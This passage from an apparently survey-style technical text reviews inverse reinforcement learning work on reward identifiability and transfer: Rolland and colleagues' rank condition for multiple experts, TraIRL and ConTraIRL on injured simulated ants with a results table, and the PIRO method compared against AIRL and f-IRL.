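### Watching experts in more than one environment

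Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' result about demonstrations from different environments into a condition checked by computing the rank of a matrix. The condition covers rewards that depend on the action.

Suppose two soft-optimal experts pursue the same reward in two environments. For the first expert,

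r(s, a) = α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)],

where v₁ is its unknown value function and E₁ averages over next states in its environment. The second expert gives an equation of the same form with π₂, v₂, γ₂ and E₂. Setting the two right-hand sides equal eliminates the reward and leaves one linear equation for each state and action, in 2|S| unknown values. Since a constant can always be added to the reward, the best possible rank is 2|S| − 1, and the experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations reaches it.

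The three-state world fails this test even with one expert from before the swap and one from after it. There are six unknown values, so the rank has to be 5, but the experts supply only four distinct equations (for a and b in S, and for leaving A and B). With γ = 0.9, the two experts establish that A is worth 2 more than B and that a and b earn the same in S, but they don't determine the reward in S relative to the rewards in A and B.

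That freedom matters only for some target environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the two experts gives an optimal policy in the target if and only if observing an expert there would add no further constraint on the reward. Equivalently, adding the target's equations must raise the rank by exactly |S|. A target in which a leads to A 70% of the time, and b leads to B 70% of the time, meets this condition. A target in which the agent can stay in S does not, because the agent then has to weigh the reward in S against the rewards in the other states.

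The two experts can also share an environment and differ only in how much they discount the future. They then determine a reward on states and actions under the same rank condition under which a single expert would determine a state-only reward, if such a reward fits.

Some uncertainty about the reward remains no matter how many experts are observed. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does, adding a bonus for good weather to the reward doesn't affect anyone's behavior. Rolland and colleagues built a 400-state grid where the wind direction changes in this way. They never recovered the full reward, but four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent under a new pattern.

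Rolland and colleagues' best case for a reward on actions is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm earns its sales plus the value of its remaining capital, minus what it spends on investment, so the reward depends directly on the action. Productivity varies independently of the firm's decisions, and with two experts the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. The recovered reward still predicted the expert's behaviour in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two experts determined the weights exactly. An analyst who knows what the expert might care about can therefore recover a reward on actions without demonstrations from further environments.

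The theory assumes that the experts' exact action probabilities and each environment's transition probabilities are known. If the transition matrices are estimated, the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix must exceed a margin proportional to the estimation error. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the margin is about 2.5 times the error. Rolland and colleagues ran tests on small, tabular problems and compared the recovered rewards with the true ones, not with AIRL's.

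### Learned abstractions and injured ants

Gui and Doshi's *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) proposes TraIRL, which learns a compressed description of the state that several source environments share and defines the reward on that description. It doesn't need a transition table, which isn't available for the ant. TraIRL is meant to transfer rewards across larger changes in dynamics. Its reward doesn't depend on the action, so, like a state-only reward, it can't express effort.

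In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) reran TraIRL on ants with only one, two or three working legs. When the legs changed but the direction of travel didn't, TraIRL reached 96% of the expert's return and their new method, ConTraIRL, reached 97%. The two researchers who wrote the TraIRL paper also worked on the rerun, so it isn't an independent test.

The harder version also varies the goal. It pairs 14 combinations of working legs with four directions of travel, giving 56 pairings. Experts demonstrated 44, and the other 12 were targets. Each target's injury and direction both appeared in the demonstrations, but never together. Gui and colleagues warn that a reward learned from such pairings without separating injury from direction may encode something specific to those pairings, citing Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized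 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), among others.

ConTraIRL trains two encoders. The dynamics encoder learns to give similar outputs for expert states with the same injury at the same stage of the movement, whatever the direction of travel. The goal encoder does the same for states with the same direction, whatever the injury. For each stage, the method averages the experts' outputs from each encoder. A learner's state earns more reward the more closely its two outputs match these averages. Further training teaches the encoders to tell experts from learners.

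The separation is imperfect. A simple classifier could read the injury from the goal encoder's output 34.5% of the time, against 20% by chance.

Gui and colleagues also built an AIRL baseline, C-AIRL, which has a state-only reward and receives the dynamics and goal labels together. They adapted it from a multi-environment version of AIRL by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024). The table also includes Gangwani and Peng's I2L, and PCIL, which rewards similarity to the expert in a learned representation. The scores are percentages of the expert's return on the unseen pairings, with standard deviations.

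| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 93 ± 2 | 95 ± 1 | 96 ± 1 | 97 ± 2 |
| PCIL | 89 ± 3 | 92 ± 2 | 91 ± 4 | 88 ± 7 |
| C-AIRL | 82 ± 11 | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 7 | 84 ± 5 |
| TraIRL | 57 ± 21 | 55 ± 25 | 51 ± 22 | 50 ± 28 |
| I2L | 52 ± 7 | 63 ± 4 | 65 ± 11 | 89 ± 2 |

C-AIRL scores 10 to 13 points below ConTraIRL but far above TraIRL, which does well only when the goal is fixed. A version of ConTraIRL with a single encoder for both factors scored 27% on the ant. C-AIRL, which also handles the factors jointly, scored 82%, so separate encoders matter a lot inside ConTraIRL, but other methods can work without them.

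These scores look much better than the 41% that Fu and colleagues' disabled ant reached, but the test was easier in several ways. The closest match to that injury is an ant with only its back legs working. Experts with that injury demonstrated running in three of the four directions, whereas Fu and colleagues trained AIRL's reward without any injured ant. ConTraIRL also trains the target policy alongside the reward, in the target environment, so its score doesn't show whether the finished reward could train a new agent. The reward takes the injury label as an input and compares the learner with experts who had the same injury, which is closer to imitation than to a single reward that stays correct in every environment.

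ConTraIRL also needs many labels. Each demonstration is labelled with its dynamics and goal, and each state with one of 20 phases of the movement. Hand-written rules, which can differ between injuries, assign the phases from quantities such as joint positions, speed and elapsed time. Gui and colleagues inferred 95.6% of the dynamics labels by clustering joint readings, but they had to know how many kinds of dynamics there were and take random actions in each.

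The most restrictive requirement is a set of expert states from the target. By default, every method received a fifth of the states from one expert trajectory in the target. On the half-cheetah, ConTraIRL scored 95% with this allowance, 53% with a tenth of the states, 27% with a twentieth and 4% with none. The other methods in that test, including TraIRL, also scored close to zero without target states. Gui and colleagues put transfer without any target data outside the scope of their work, but AIRL was meant to solve that problem.

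### A reward learned without a classifier

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) avoid adversarial training between a classifier and a policy in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Their method, PIRO, adjusts a reward to make the demonstrations more likely and limits how far the reward can move in each round. They prove that a strict version never lowers the likelihood if the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward in every round and the number of actions is finite. The proof doesn't cover PIRO itself, which uses a looser limit and only a few rounds of SAC. PIRO learns its reward directly, and that reward can depend on both state and action or on the state alone.

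To test transfer, Chen and colleagues learned a reward in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, then added random wind and trained a new policy on that reward. They report that the policy generally coped with the wind but sometimes failed. Their figure shows sample flights without scores, with no copied policy or AIRL agent for comparison. A lander corrects its course at every step, so a policy trained without wind might have coped too. Unlike ConTraIRL's test, this one uses no expert data from the new environment, but it is much weaker evidence of transfer.

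Their imitation benchmark does include AIRL. In it, the environment stays the same and each method gets one demonstration per simulated body. On the ant, AIRL averaged 991 over five runs, against 5,967 for PIRO and 5,926 for the expert. It scored 2,251 on the half-cheetah, against the expert's 12,266, and stayed below 100 on the hopper and walker. Ni and colleagues had similar failures in 2020.

f-IRL did just as badly in the same benchmark, with 980 on the ant and slightly less than zero on the half-cheetah. Yet f-IRL had worked on the half-cheetah for Ni and colleagues and on the ant for Hoshino and colleagues. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same batch sizes and number of training steps, which may not have suited f-IRL, and the same could be true of AIRL.
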